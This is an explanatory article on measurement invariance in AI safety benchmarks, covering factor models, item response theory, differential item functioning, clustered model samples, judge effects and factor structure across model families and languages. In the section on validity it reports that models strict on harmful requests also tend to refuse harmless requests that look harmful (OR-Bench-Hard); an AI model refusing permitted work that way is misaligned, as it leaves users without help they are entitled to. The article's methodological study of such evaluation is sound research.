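# Measurement invariance of AI safety benchmarks across model families and languages

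## What it means for a safety score to measure the same thing in two groups

A test has measurement invariance when two respondents who are equal in the trait it measures can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists developed the idea for questionnaires and examinations, where the groups are countries, sexes or age bands. Evaluators now test language models by giving them harmful or misleading requests, scoring their answers, and comparing the scores across developers, types of model and languages.

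Two groups of models can differ in average safety score without differing in safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on HarmBench, a set of about 400 requests for harmful or copyrighted material. Closed models, which are reachable only through the developer's service, averaged 0.776, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 0.507. The averages alone do not show whether the closed models decline dangerous requests more often, or whether the requests or the grading procedure favour one group over another that is equally safe.

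### Benchmarks, aggregate scores and factors

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, and an item is one test prompt together with the rule that scores the response. For the HarmBench scores above, two language models graded each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. The same prompts with a more lenient rule would be different items. The respondent is the unit that takes the test, either a language model or one model under one fixed setting.

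Most suites of benchmarks report an aggregate score, a single number that averages over items or benchmarks. HELM Safety, the leaderboard behind the HarmBench figures, averages five benchmarks. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that simple averaging treats all items as interchangeable and equally difficult, which they almost never are. Two models can also get the same aggregate score for different reasons, one because it refuses well and the other because it answers truthfully.

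People usually want safety scores to tell them about an underlying trait, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Psychometricians call such an unobserved trait a factor and infer it from how scores rise and fall together across respondents. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) bases its whole account of AI evaluation on estimating hidden properties from observed responses. This inference requires a model of how the factor produces the score.

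### From the factor to the score

The standard model is a straight line with noise around it:

x = ν + λξ + ε

Here x is the score of one respondent on one item or benchmark, and ξ (xi) is the respondent's value on the factor. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the score changes when the factor rises by one unit. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected score of a respondent whose factor value is zero. The residual ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, such as chance variation in the wording of a response or a judge's error. Residuals average zero, and the model normally assumes that they are uncorrelated across items. Each item or benchmark has its own intercept, loading and residual variance. If there are several factors, each adds its own λξ term.

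A factor has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, describe two common ways to do this. The analyst can fix one item's intercept at 0 and its loading at 1, which gives the factor that item's scale, or set the factor's mean to 0 and its variance to 1. Under the second convention, a factor value of zero means average safety among respondents rather than an absence of safety.

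The straight line suits scores that can take many values, such as an average over a benchmark. A single item usually yields only a pass or a fail, and a straight line would sooner or later predict a chance of passing above 1 or below 0. Item response theory, the part of psychometrics that deals with single items, bends the line into an S-shaped curve. Its two-parameter model is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

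where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The letter θ (theta) is the factor again, under its traditional name of ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which a respondent passes the item half the time. The discrimination a governs how steeply the chance of passing climbs around that point.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 chat models. They treated the chat models as test-takers, the prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. "Ability" on a set of harmful requests then means readiness to refuse them. Within each benchmark, the items' discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected the simpler model in which all items discriminate equally. Some prompts therefore separate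 safe from less safe models sharply and others barely do, but a plain average weights them equally.

The two models are closely related. Multiplying out a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, which is the same straight line with loading λ = a and intercept ν = −ab. Cole and Lacey use an item with a loading of 1.5 and an intercept of 0.25, so its discrimination is 1.5 and its difficulty is −0.25/1.5, or about −0.17. A respondent at factor value zero passes it with probability σ(0.25), about 0.56. Discrimination is thus the same as the loading, and difficulty corresponds to the intercept with the sign reversed, since a harder item has a lower intercept. But the intercept also depends on discrimination, so two groups for which an item is equally difficult but differently discriminating will generally have different intercepts.

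### The formal definition

Write X for the scores, ξ for the factor and G for the group. Measurement invariance holds when

P(X | ξ, G) = P(X | ξ)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the distribution of scores among respondents in a certain group with a certain factor value, and the right side is the distribution among all respondents with that factor value. If the two are equal for every group and every factor value, then once you know a model's factor value, knowing who built it doesn't help you predict its scores. The definition goes back to *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993).

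Equality of whole distributions is a strict requirement, and analysts often test a weaker one, that the expected score at each factor value is the same in every group. For pass/fail items the two requirements are equivalent, because the probability of a pass determines the whole distribution. Both allow groups to differ in how much of the factor they have, so one group can be far safer than the other on a perfectly invariant test.

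Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that invariance between language models "cannot be taken for granted", even though the models all receive the same prompts. Developers train their models to different degrees on different data, so models can reach the same score in different ways. Their example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model further on legal text will raise its average score, but nobody would conclude that its general intelligence had gone up. The same argument applies to safety benchmarks, since one developer may have trained on requests that closely resemble those in a benchmark and another may not.

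### Four levels of invariance, and what each permits

Analysts usually approach the definition in stages, each of which adds a demand to the one before.

Configural invariance requires each group to have the same number of factors, with the same items loading on the same factors. It would fail if refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully were separate traits in one model family but always rose and fell together in another. A safety score would then measure different things in the two families, so the scores could not be meaningfully compared. If configural invariance holds, researchers can describe both groups in terms of the same traits, but this alone does not justify comparing their scores.

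Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal across groups. One unit of the factor then corresponds to the same number of points in each group, so differences within the groups become comparable. If a new release scores 0.05 above its predecessor in each of two model families, and chance played no part, the factor rose by the same amount in both, because each family's intercept cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Correlations and regression slopes involving the factor likewise depend on differences within groups. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a psychological study in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, stops at this level because it examines how traits relate to one another within each country rather than comparing trait levels between countries. Metric invariance is also enough for an AI researcher who wants to know whether refusal rises equally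 fast with model size in two families.

Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, which makes group means comparable. The difference between two groups' mean scores is then the loading multiplied by the difference between their factor means, so groups with equal factor means have equal expected scores. Interpreting the gap between 0.776 and 0.507 as a difference in safety assumes scalar invariance.

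Strict invariance adds the requirement that residual variances be equal, meaning that scores scatter around their predicted values by the same amount in each group. It is the level for comparing the reliability of scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from the factor rather than noise. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives a formula that shows an extra condition, because reliability also depends on the spread of the factor. Suppose noise contributes 1 unit of variance to the total score in both groups, while the factor contributes 4 units in a varied group of models and 1 unit in a group of near-identical ones. Reliability is then 0.80 in the varied group and 0.50 in the other, although the test is strictly invariant.

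Psychometricians disagree about which level of invariance a comparison requires. Sočan describes scalar invariance as the generally accepted standard for practical purposes. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance, and Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for any comparison of a trait across groups.

Even strict invariance does not fully justify comparing the scores of two particular models from different groups, which readers of leaderboards do constantly. It guarantees that models with equal factor values have equal expected scores, but not that models with equal scores have equal expected factor values. Because scores are noisy, the best estimate of a model's factor value lies between the value implied by its score and the average of its group. Sočan calculates that with a reliability of 0.80 in both groups and factor means one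 standard deviation apart, two models with identical scores, one from each group, still differ by 0.2 standard deviations in their expected factor values, in favour of the model from the higher group. At a reliability of 0.95 the difference shrinks to 0.05, so it hardly matters for a precise test.

### The same failures in single items

The four levels apply to a test as a whole. Researchers using item response theory instead examine each item separately. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents of equal ability from different groups pass it at different rates.

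DIF is uniform when the item is harder for one group at every level of ability. That group's curve is equally steep but lies further to the right, which is the item-level version of unequal intercepts. DIF is non-uniform when the size of the disadvantage changes with ability, typically because the item discriminates more sharply in one group. The curves then have different slopes and cross, so the item favours one group among weaker respondents and the other among stronger ones. Non-uniform DIF corresponds to unequal loadings.

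Uniform DIF is constant on the scale inside the logistic function, not in percentage points. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 in both groups and a difficulty of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Respondents with an ability of 0 pass it 50% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second. At an ability of 4, they pass it 98% and 95% of the time. The same shift in difficulty lowers the pass rate by 23 points in the middle of the curve and 3 near the top, so a benchmark that nearly all models pass can contain a lot of DIF that barely affects the averages. Shifts of about this size do occur. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average shift from English of roughly 22 percentage points, at the item's own difficulty level, on two multilingual capability benchmarks.

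### An invented example

Suppose two groups of models, A and B, take the same safety benchmark, and every model in both groups has a factor value of exactly 1. The loading is 0.10 in both groups, but the intercept is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Ignoring noise, the models in A score 0.60 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.70 and those in B score 0.50 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.60. A leaderboard would show group A ten points ahead, even though the groups are equally safe and the whole gap comes from how the benchmark measures them.

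A gap like this could arise from phrasing alone. AdvBench, one of the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, recognises refusals by matching responses against a list of strings. A model family that refused as often as another, but in words missing from the list, would lose points on every such item.

Now leave the intercepts as they are and raise the loading in group B to 0.20.

| Factor value | Score in A (0.60 + 0.10ξ) | Score in B, loading 0.10 | Gap, A minus B | Score in B, loading 0.20 | Gap, A minus B |
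|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

If the loadings are equal, the false gap is the same at every factor value, and anyone who knows its size can subtract it. No single correction works when the loadings are unequal, because the gap then varies with the factor value. Group A appears 20 points better among the least safe models and 10 points worse among the safest. The gap is zero at a factor value of 1, so equal average scores don't show that the test works the same way in both groups.

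The example also shows why the problem cannot be detected from one score. An observer who sees only 0.70 and 0.60 could explain them equally well by intercepts of 0.60 in both groups and a factor value of 0 in group B. Observers can distinguish these explanations if they have several scores that depend on the same factor, because a real difference in the factor lowers each score in proportion to its loading, whereas a lower intercept on one benchmark lowers only that benchmark's score. But if every intercept in group B were lower in exact proportion to its loading, no statistical test could distinguish this from group B being less safe. Researchers therefore need some assumption from outside the scores about which items behave alike in both groups.

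### Real differences, noise and invalid tests

Non-invariance is easily confused with three other things, and the first is an ordinary difference between groups. Cole and Lacey use the term "impact" for group differences in the mean or spread of the factor itself. Impact is not a defect in the test, and it is usually what the comparison was meant to find. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) separates impact from non-invariance by modeling refusals with one term for a model's loss of safety in a given language and another for the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in that language. A large gap in averages is therefore not evidence of DIF. Stewart and colleagues found no HarmBench item that behaved differently for closed and open-weight models matched on ability, even though the two groups' averages were 0.776 and 0.507.

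Unreliability is a separate problem because it shrinks as the test gets longer. If passes were independent, the estimated pass rate of a model with a true rate of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.023 on 400 items and 0.005 on 10,000. Federiakin observes that benchmarks are so long that reliability is generally not a concern. But the gap between groups A and B would still be 0.10 after a million items of the same kind, only with a narrower margin of error. Similarly, Truong and Koyejo note that a judge's systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, can be perfectly reliable and so go undetected in an analysis of reliability.

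A test is valid if it measures the trait it is named for. Stewart and colleagues adopt a strict definition from the philosophy of measurement, under which a test is valid for a trait only if the trait exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A test can meet every level of invariance and still fail this condition. Sühr and colleagues raise the possibility that benchmarks of "intelligence" do so, since their scores may agree with one another because they all follow the amount of computing power used in training. In the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well at refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Such a refusal score largely measures strictness, a readiness to decline whatever looks dangerous. It might measure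 strictness equally well in every model family and language, and a buyer who took it for safety would then be misled to the same degree everywhere.

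## Choosing the models, the groups and the responses

Every test of invariance starts from a table of responses, with a row for each respondent, a column for each item and a label for each respondent's group. Analysts decide what goes into that table before they fit any statistical model, and a poor choice can produce a false finding of non-invariance or hide a real one.

### What counts as one respondent

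A language model can give different responses to the same prompt because the software draws each word at random from a list of likely ones. Settings such as temperature control how random the draw is. An evaluator can fill the table with responses from different models, from one model at several settings, or from repeated samples of one model at one setting. Only different models add respondents that are even roughly independent.

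*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 model configurations in ten languages on the 315 harmful requests of MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark. It collected ten responses from each configuration to each request in each language, about 1.9 million in total. The configurations came from only 16 underlying models, most of them run at four settings with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. Two configurations of the same model differed in estimated ability by 0.044 on average. Configurations of different models differed by 0.465, even when their overall failure rates were within one percentage point of each other. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ability that lies between underlying models, was 0.997.

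A standard formula for clustered samples converts this into an effective number of respondents:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the average number of rows per model and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 61 rows, 3.8 rows per model and a correlation of 0.997, the effective number is 16. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so treating the 61 rows as independent would make the standard errors for average ability about half as large as they should be.

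When the researchers refitted their statistical model to the 16 models at one setting each, the ranking by ability barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). The ability values moved by 0.58 on average, but the two sets still correlated at 0.999, as happens when a scale's zero point or unit shifts with the pool of models. Abilities from separately fitted pools therefore can't be compared directly.

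Some settings affect results much more than temperature does. The same study counted the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of xAI's Grok as different models. One non-reasoning configuration gave unsafe responses 28.1% of the time, and one reasoning configuration did so 5.3% of the time. Researchers can therefore decide whether a setting needs its own row by comparing the spread across settings with the spread across models.

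Sampling each prompt several times makes each cell of the table more precise. In one simulation with a single true factor, the main dimension in the data accounted for 24% of the variance with one sample per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A model's ten samples for a prompt belong in one cell, for example as the number of safe responses out of ten. Entering them as ten rows would repeat the mistake of counting settings as models.

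Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead took one response per prompt at a temperature of zero, which in principle always selects the most likely word. When they collected responses again, the median service's result still changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness whose judge measures similarity to reference answers. One service's responses differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with an expected 2.0%. If an evaluator tests two groups months apart, the difference between their results may partly reflect when each was tested.

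### Separate groups and repeated measurements

Grouping the models by developer, access or training stage puts each model in exactly one group, as the standard multi-group methods assume. But the three groupings overlap with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer mainly closed models, supply 32 of the 81 models that Stewart and colleagues analysed, so comparing closed with open-weight models in that pool partly means comparing developers.

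Model size is another confounder. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted factor models to capability scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. If one group consists mostly of small models and the other spans a wide range, the two can show different factors or loadings because of size alone. Analysts can match the groups on size or include size in the factor model, but developers of closed models seldom publish it.

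Languages are different because the same models answer in all of them. The 61 configurations are the English group, the Swahili group and eight other groups at once. For model i in language L, the straight-line model of a single item becomes

x_iL = ν_L + λ_L ξ_iL + ε_iL

An ordinary multi-group analysis treats the English and Swahili scores as coming from different respondents and so fixes every correlation between them at zero. But a model that refuses readily in English will usually do so in Swahili, so the factors ξ correlate across languages. The residuals ε also correlate, because a model trained on a particular request may refuse it in both languages whatever its general level of safety. The appropriate table has one row per model and one column for each item in each language, so that the analyst can estimate both kinds of correlation.

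Suppose the same n models are tested in two languages, and their scores have standard deviation s in each language and correlation r between languages. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then s√(2(1 − r)/n). At r = 0.8, an analyst who assumes the two sets of scores are independent gets a standard error 2.2 times the correct value and may miss a real difference between the languages. Counting different settings of one model as separate models has the opposite effect and makes differences look more certain than they are.

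For MultiJail, a table of this kind would need 3,150 columns for 61 rows. Averaging over the prompts in each of MultiJail's 18 harm categories and taking two languages at a time reduces that to 36 columns, but hides differences between prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* avoids the wide table by giving each model one general ability, shared by all languages, plus a deviation for each language. The general ability accounts for the correlation between factors. The formula has no term for a model that handles one request unusually in every language, so it does not model the correlated residuals.

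### How many models are enough

Human psychometric datasets tend to have thousands of test-takers, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, but datasets of language models have many more items than respondents.

| Study | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 models tested; 169 with responses on all eight benchmarks; 134 with a valid score on every item | 5,067 |
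| *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* | 102 and 103 models on two capability benchmarks | 250 and 400 per language |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic | 398 |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 61 configurations of 16 models | 315 per language |

The size of the smallest group matters more than the size of the pool. Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, a minimum they call pragmatic rather than validated. They did not estimate separate item parameters for OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11 models), because nobody has established that such estimates are adequate with groups of those sizes. They cite Botter's *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026) for the view that this question is unsettled for small groups of related models. They acknowledge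 that the same uncertainty applies to the simpler screening methods they used instead.

Such small groups can reveal little. If half the models in each group pass an item, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so only a gap of about 36 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Correcting for testing 398 items would raise that threshold. Loadings are estimated even less precisely. A loading behaves much like a correlation between the item and the factor, and a correlation of 0.70 estimated from 11 respondents has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.92. With 21 respondents, the interval still runs from 0.38 to 0.87. Both calculations assume that the models are independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

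Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well estimates of item discrimination hold up in a different sample of models. They split their language models at random into two halves and fitted the two-parameter item response model to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. On average over ten splits, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The loss is partly a result of selecting the top items from a small sample. If every language model above some ability passes an item and every one below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, with infinite discrimination. In a small sample, a few items will show this pattern by chance, and they will be among the 25 selected.

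Regularization reduces the problem. When the researchers added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the ordinary range, retention rose to 68% and 76%. The loss among the items that look best is still about a quarter to a third.

The two halves were random, so they did not differ systematically. If they had come from two different developers, an analyst could have mistaken the same drop in discrimination for a severe failure of metric invariance, because noisy loadings look like unequal ones. Loadings estimated for a single developer would probably be noisier still, since each half had up to 96 models and the largest developer in the pool, Alibaba, supplied only 36. Priors do not solve this problem, because they affect estimates more when there are fewer data. The same prior can shrink the loadings of a group of 11 models more than those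 of a group of 21, which may create a difference or conceal one.

The remedy is to measure how large a difference noise alone produces. An analyst can split group A at random into A1 and A2, and group B into B1 and B2, then fit the statistical model to each part. Any difference in loadings between A1 and A2, or between B1 and B2, is noise. The analyst then compares A1 with B1, preferably with parts of equal size, and repeats the procedure over many random splits. There is evidence of non-invariance only if the loadings differ clearly more between groups than within them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports a check of this kind. Models refitted on separate halves of the pool agreed strongly within each language, so noise alone does not explain the weak agreement on discrimination between languages. The check is impossible for the 11 Anthropic models because each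 part would have only five or six, and an analyst with so few models cannot test for equal loadings at all.

### Models that share ancestors

Larger pools exist, but many of the models in them are related. Developers routinely fine-tune an existing model by training it further, merge the weights of several models, quantize a model by storing its weights less precisely, or distil a model by training another on its outputs. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that many entries derive from a small number of originals, and that treating them as independent inflates precision and biases the structure towards the dominant families.

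Related models tend to have similar abilities, which lowers the effective number of respondents just as extra temperature settings do. If 100 entries consist of 20 originals with five versions each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.8, the formula above gives about 24 independent models. Related models also share quirks on particular items because they inherit the same training data. An analyst may mistake such a quirk for an extra factor, or for DIF if the related models all belong to one group. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that such clustering may have inflated the differences they found between OpenAI and Anthropic. They set their threshold for flagging items by simulating responses from the fitted statistical model, which treats AI models as independent once their abilities are known, so the simulations do not reproduce inherited quirks.

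Company names are a poor guide to descent. In the pool of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, five models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have "llama" in their names because they derive from Meta's models. One of them is a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so it descends from both a Meta model and a DeepSeek model. An analyst has to decide whether "family" means developer or descent and assign such cases before looking at the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found two catalogue entries that apparently led to the same model. The two entries' results differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, while each entry's own results differed on about 10% when it was tested twice.

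The simplest remedy is to keep one model per lineage, chosen at random, and repeat the analysis with other choices, but this discards data that may already be scarce. Resampling by lineage keeps all the data. The analyst draws whole lineages at random with replacement, refits the statistical model, repeats this several hundred times, and takes the spread of the estimates as the standard error. This method needs a fair number of lineages in each group, and five would be far too few. Neither method helps when a group has only one lineage. The comparison then describes those particular models and doesn't support claims about the developer's models in general.

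A third approach is to leave out one family at a time. If unequal loadings disappear when a single family is removed, the finding was about that family. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports a related test of prediction, scored by the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen safe response above an unsafe one. With responses held out at random, the item response model scored 0.939 and the best simple baseline 0.894. With whole families held out, the model scored 0.834, below the 0.863 from looking up each prompt's average in each language. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the method has no ability estimate for a family absent from the fitting data. But a random split also leaves responses from the same model at other temperatures in the fitting data, so a high score on it is weak evidence that item parameters will hold for a new family.

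### Tests that nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when almost all respondents pass almost all items. Of the four HELM Safety datasets that plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, Stewart and colleagues found three with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, left enough variation to analyse. If 11 independent models each pass an item with probability 0.94, the chance that all of them pass is 0.51, so about half the items would not vary within that group. Analysts cannot estimate a loading for an item that does not vary. They usually drop items that are constant across the whole pool, but for a test of invariance they have to check within each group.

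*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem in research that uses language models to simulate human test-takers. When the simulated test-takers are too alike, estimates of item difficulty bunch together and become unreliable, especially for easy items. If one group varies less than another, items could therefore appear to differ in difficulty between the groups when they do not.

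Saturation depends as much on the pool of models as on the test. Adding older or weaker models restores variation, but it also brings back the size factor that Kearns describes. Selecting strong models has the reverse effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses the top instruction-tuned models under 20 billion parameters on a leaderboard, which limits differences in size but probably also narrows the spread of ability. Any choice of pool can affect the results, so analysts should set the rule for including models before they see the scores and apply it equally to every group.

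### Missing responses and the judge

Studies also lose models after testing. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 23 lacked results on at least one benchmark, and the judge failed on at least one item for another 35. The missing benchmark results removed three of Anthropic's six models but none of Alibaba's 36. When *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* repeated its analysis on XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, it lost eight of its 24 Gemini configurations to technical errors.

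Item response models can use incomplete rows, so the evaluator can keep an AI model that has an unscored item. These methods assume that the gaps are unrelated to how the AI model would have scored. This is doubtful if, for example, a provider's filter blocks a harmful request and returns an error. The user receives no harmful content, but the table shows a missing value where a refusal may belong. The evaluator should count missing responses by group and check whether scoring them as safe or as unsafe changes the result.

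The scoring rule is part of the item, so every group needs the same judge and the same cutoff. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* replaced its usual judge, GPT-5.2, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a subset of 9,450 responses. The failure rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for a Grok configuration, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for DeepSeek's model. An evaluator who used different judges for different developers could easily mistake shifts of this size for real differences. The study's cutoff counted responses scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 as safe, including refusals that give some general information. A family that tends to refuse the harmful part and discuss the rest would do worse under the full-marks rule of Stewart and colleagues.

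Using one judge throughout is necessary but may not be enough, since a judge can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 perfectly in Swahili and almost perfectly in English (an average kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.96), but less well in Bengali and Chinese (0.73 in both). These figures are rough because there were only 30 responses per language. Using different judges for different benchmarks is also risky. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used each benchmark's own scoring method, and the only two benchmarks scored by matching strings, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the two that define one of their three factors. That factor may therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals.

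### A checklist before fitting

- Count underlying models and lineages, and report both beside the number of rows.
- Combine repeated samples into one cell, and collect every group's responses over the same period.
- Treat developers, access types and training stages as separate groups, and languages as repeated measurements of the same models.
- Compare the groups' sizes, ages and spread of ability, and remove items that are constant within a group.
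- Run the split-half comparison inside each group, keeping relatives in the same half. If a group is too small to split, do not test its loadings.
- Tabulate missing responses by group.
- Use one judge and one cutoff throughout, and check a sample from every group by hand.

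## Fixing the structure that is to be compared

Before testing whether loadings are equal in two groups, an analyst has to decide on the test's structure, which is the number of factors and which scores load on each. Three 2026 analyses of safety benchmarks found different numbers of factors, ranging from one to three or more. Each pooled models from different groups, which can produce a factor that reflects only a difference in group averages.

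### From correlations to factors

If two standardised scores have only one factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on one factor would correlate at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If two benchmarks load on different factors, the product also includes φ (phi), the correlation between the factors:

r = λ₁ φ λ₂

Factor analysis estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. In an exploratory analysis, every score may load on every factor. Many sets of loadings then reproduce the correlations equally well, so the analyst chooses one by rotating the factors, usually towards a pattern in which each score loads heavily on a single factor. In a confirmatory analysis, as Kearns explains, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance to state a hypothesis about which scores reflect which trait.

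Tests of invariance normally use a confirmatory structure, which can come from the benchmark's design or from an exploratory analysis. The exploratory analysis preferably uses models left out of the later test, because a structure chosen to suit one sample will overfit that sample.

### Ways to choose the number of factors

Most methods begin with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variance each successive dimension accounts for. They add up to the number of scores, so eight uncorrelated benchmarks would have eight eigenvalues of 1, while eight perfect measures of one trait would have one eigenvalue of 8 and seven of 0. Some researchers look at the share of variance in the first dimension. Others divide the first eigenvalue by the second and accept a single factor if the ratio exceeds 3. Neither rule allows for the slight correlations that unrelated scores always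 show by chance in a small sample.

Parallel analysis allows for chance by generating many random datasets of the same size and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random data. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the first dimension of the ranked scores of 18 models accounted for 40.8% of the variance. That passed the audit's 40% rule, but parallel analysis supported no factor. The result was clearer in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where parallel analysis of ten capability benchmarks and 156 models indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

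Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. The two most common are

RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df(N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ²₀ − df₀, χ² − df, 0)

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures the misfit of the factor model, N is the number of respondents, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all scores are uncorrelated. RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom, and analysts usually want it below 0.06. CFI is the proportion of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

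Adding factors always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the analyst can also check how well the model predicts responses held out of the fitting. A common measure of error is log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the observed response. The information criteria AIC and BIC address the same problem by adding a penalty for each parameter, and BIC's penalty is heavier except in very small samples.

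A structure can fit the data well but predict held-out responses poorly. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most flexible had the best RMSEA (0.04) but a probability of only 0.77 of ranking a correct held-out response above an incorrect one. A structure of six unrelated factors had the worst RMSEA (0.09) but a probability of 0.95. Two structures did well on both measures: one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark (0.05 and 0.95), and one in which the general factor acts through the benchmark factors (0.05 and 0.94). The researchers also refitted each structure after randomly assigning items to benchmarks. If a structure fits nearly as well with scrambled items, its fit comes from flexibility and not from the real grouping.

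### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated each language model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks separately, then factor-analysed the resulting table of 134 models by eight abilities. A one-factor model accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA = 0.32). A two-factor model accounted for 69% (CFI = 0.88), and a three-factor model for 77% (CFI = 0.97).

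They named the factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

- Refusal strictness combines three sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) with OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless requests load in the opposite direction.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests.

Strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

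Other criteria gave different numbers of factors. Parallel analysis supported three factors in the version matched to the factor analysis method used and two in the version based on principal components. RMSEA never fell to the 0.06 cutoff, but this is weak evidence against three factors. A three-factor model of eight benchmarks has only seven degrees of freedom, so with 134 respondents, even a correct model would miss the cutoff by chance about one time in six.

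Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also skipped the first stage and fitted item response models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items, testing each on language models left out of the fitting. Dividing their held-out log-likelihoods by the number of responses gives a log-loss of 0.416 for one dimension, 0.394 for two, 0.384 for three and 0.380 for four. BIC was best at two dimensions. They conclude that at least two abilities are well supported and that the third is less certain.

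The third factor is also the hardest to interpret. It rests on two benchmarks, and one correlation cannot determine two loadings, so the estimates depend on how those benchmarks relate to the other six. Both also score responses by matching strings, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) analysed 53 models and the benchmarks they labelled as testing reasoning, comprehension or refusal. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their correlation much better than whether they claimed to measure the same concept.

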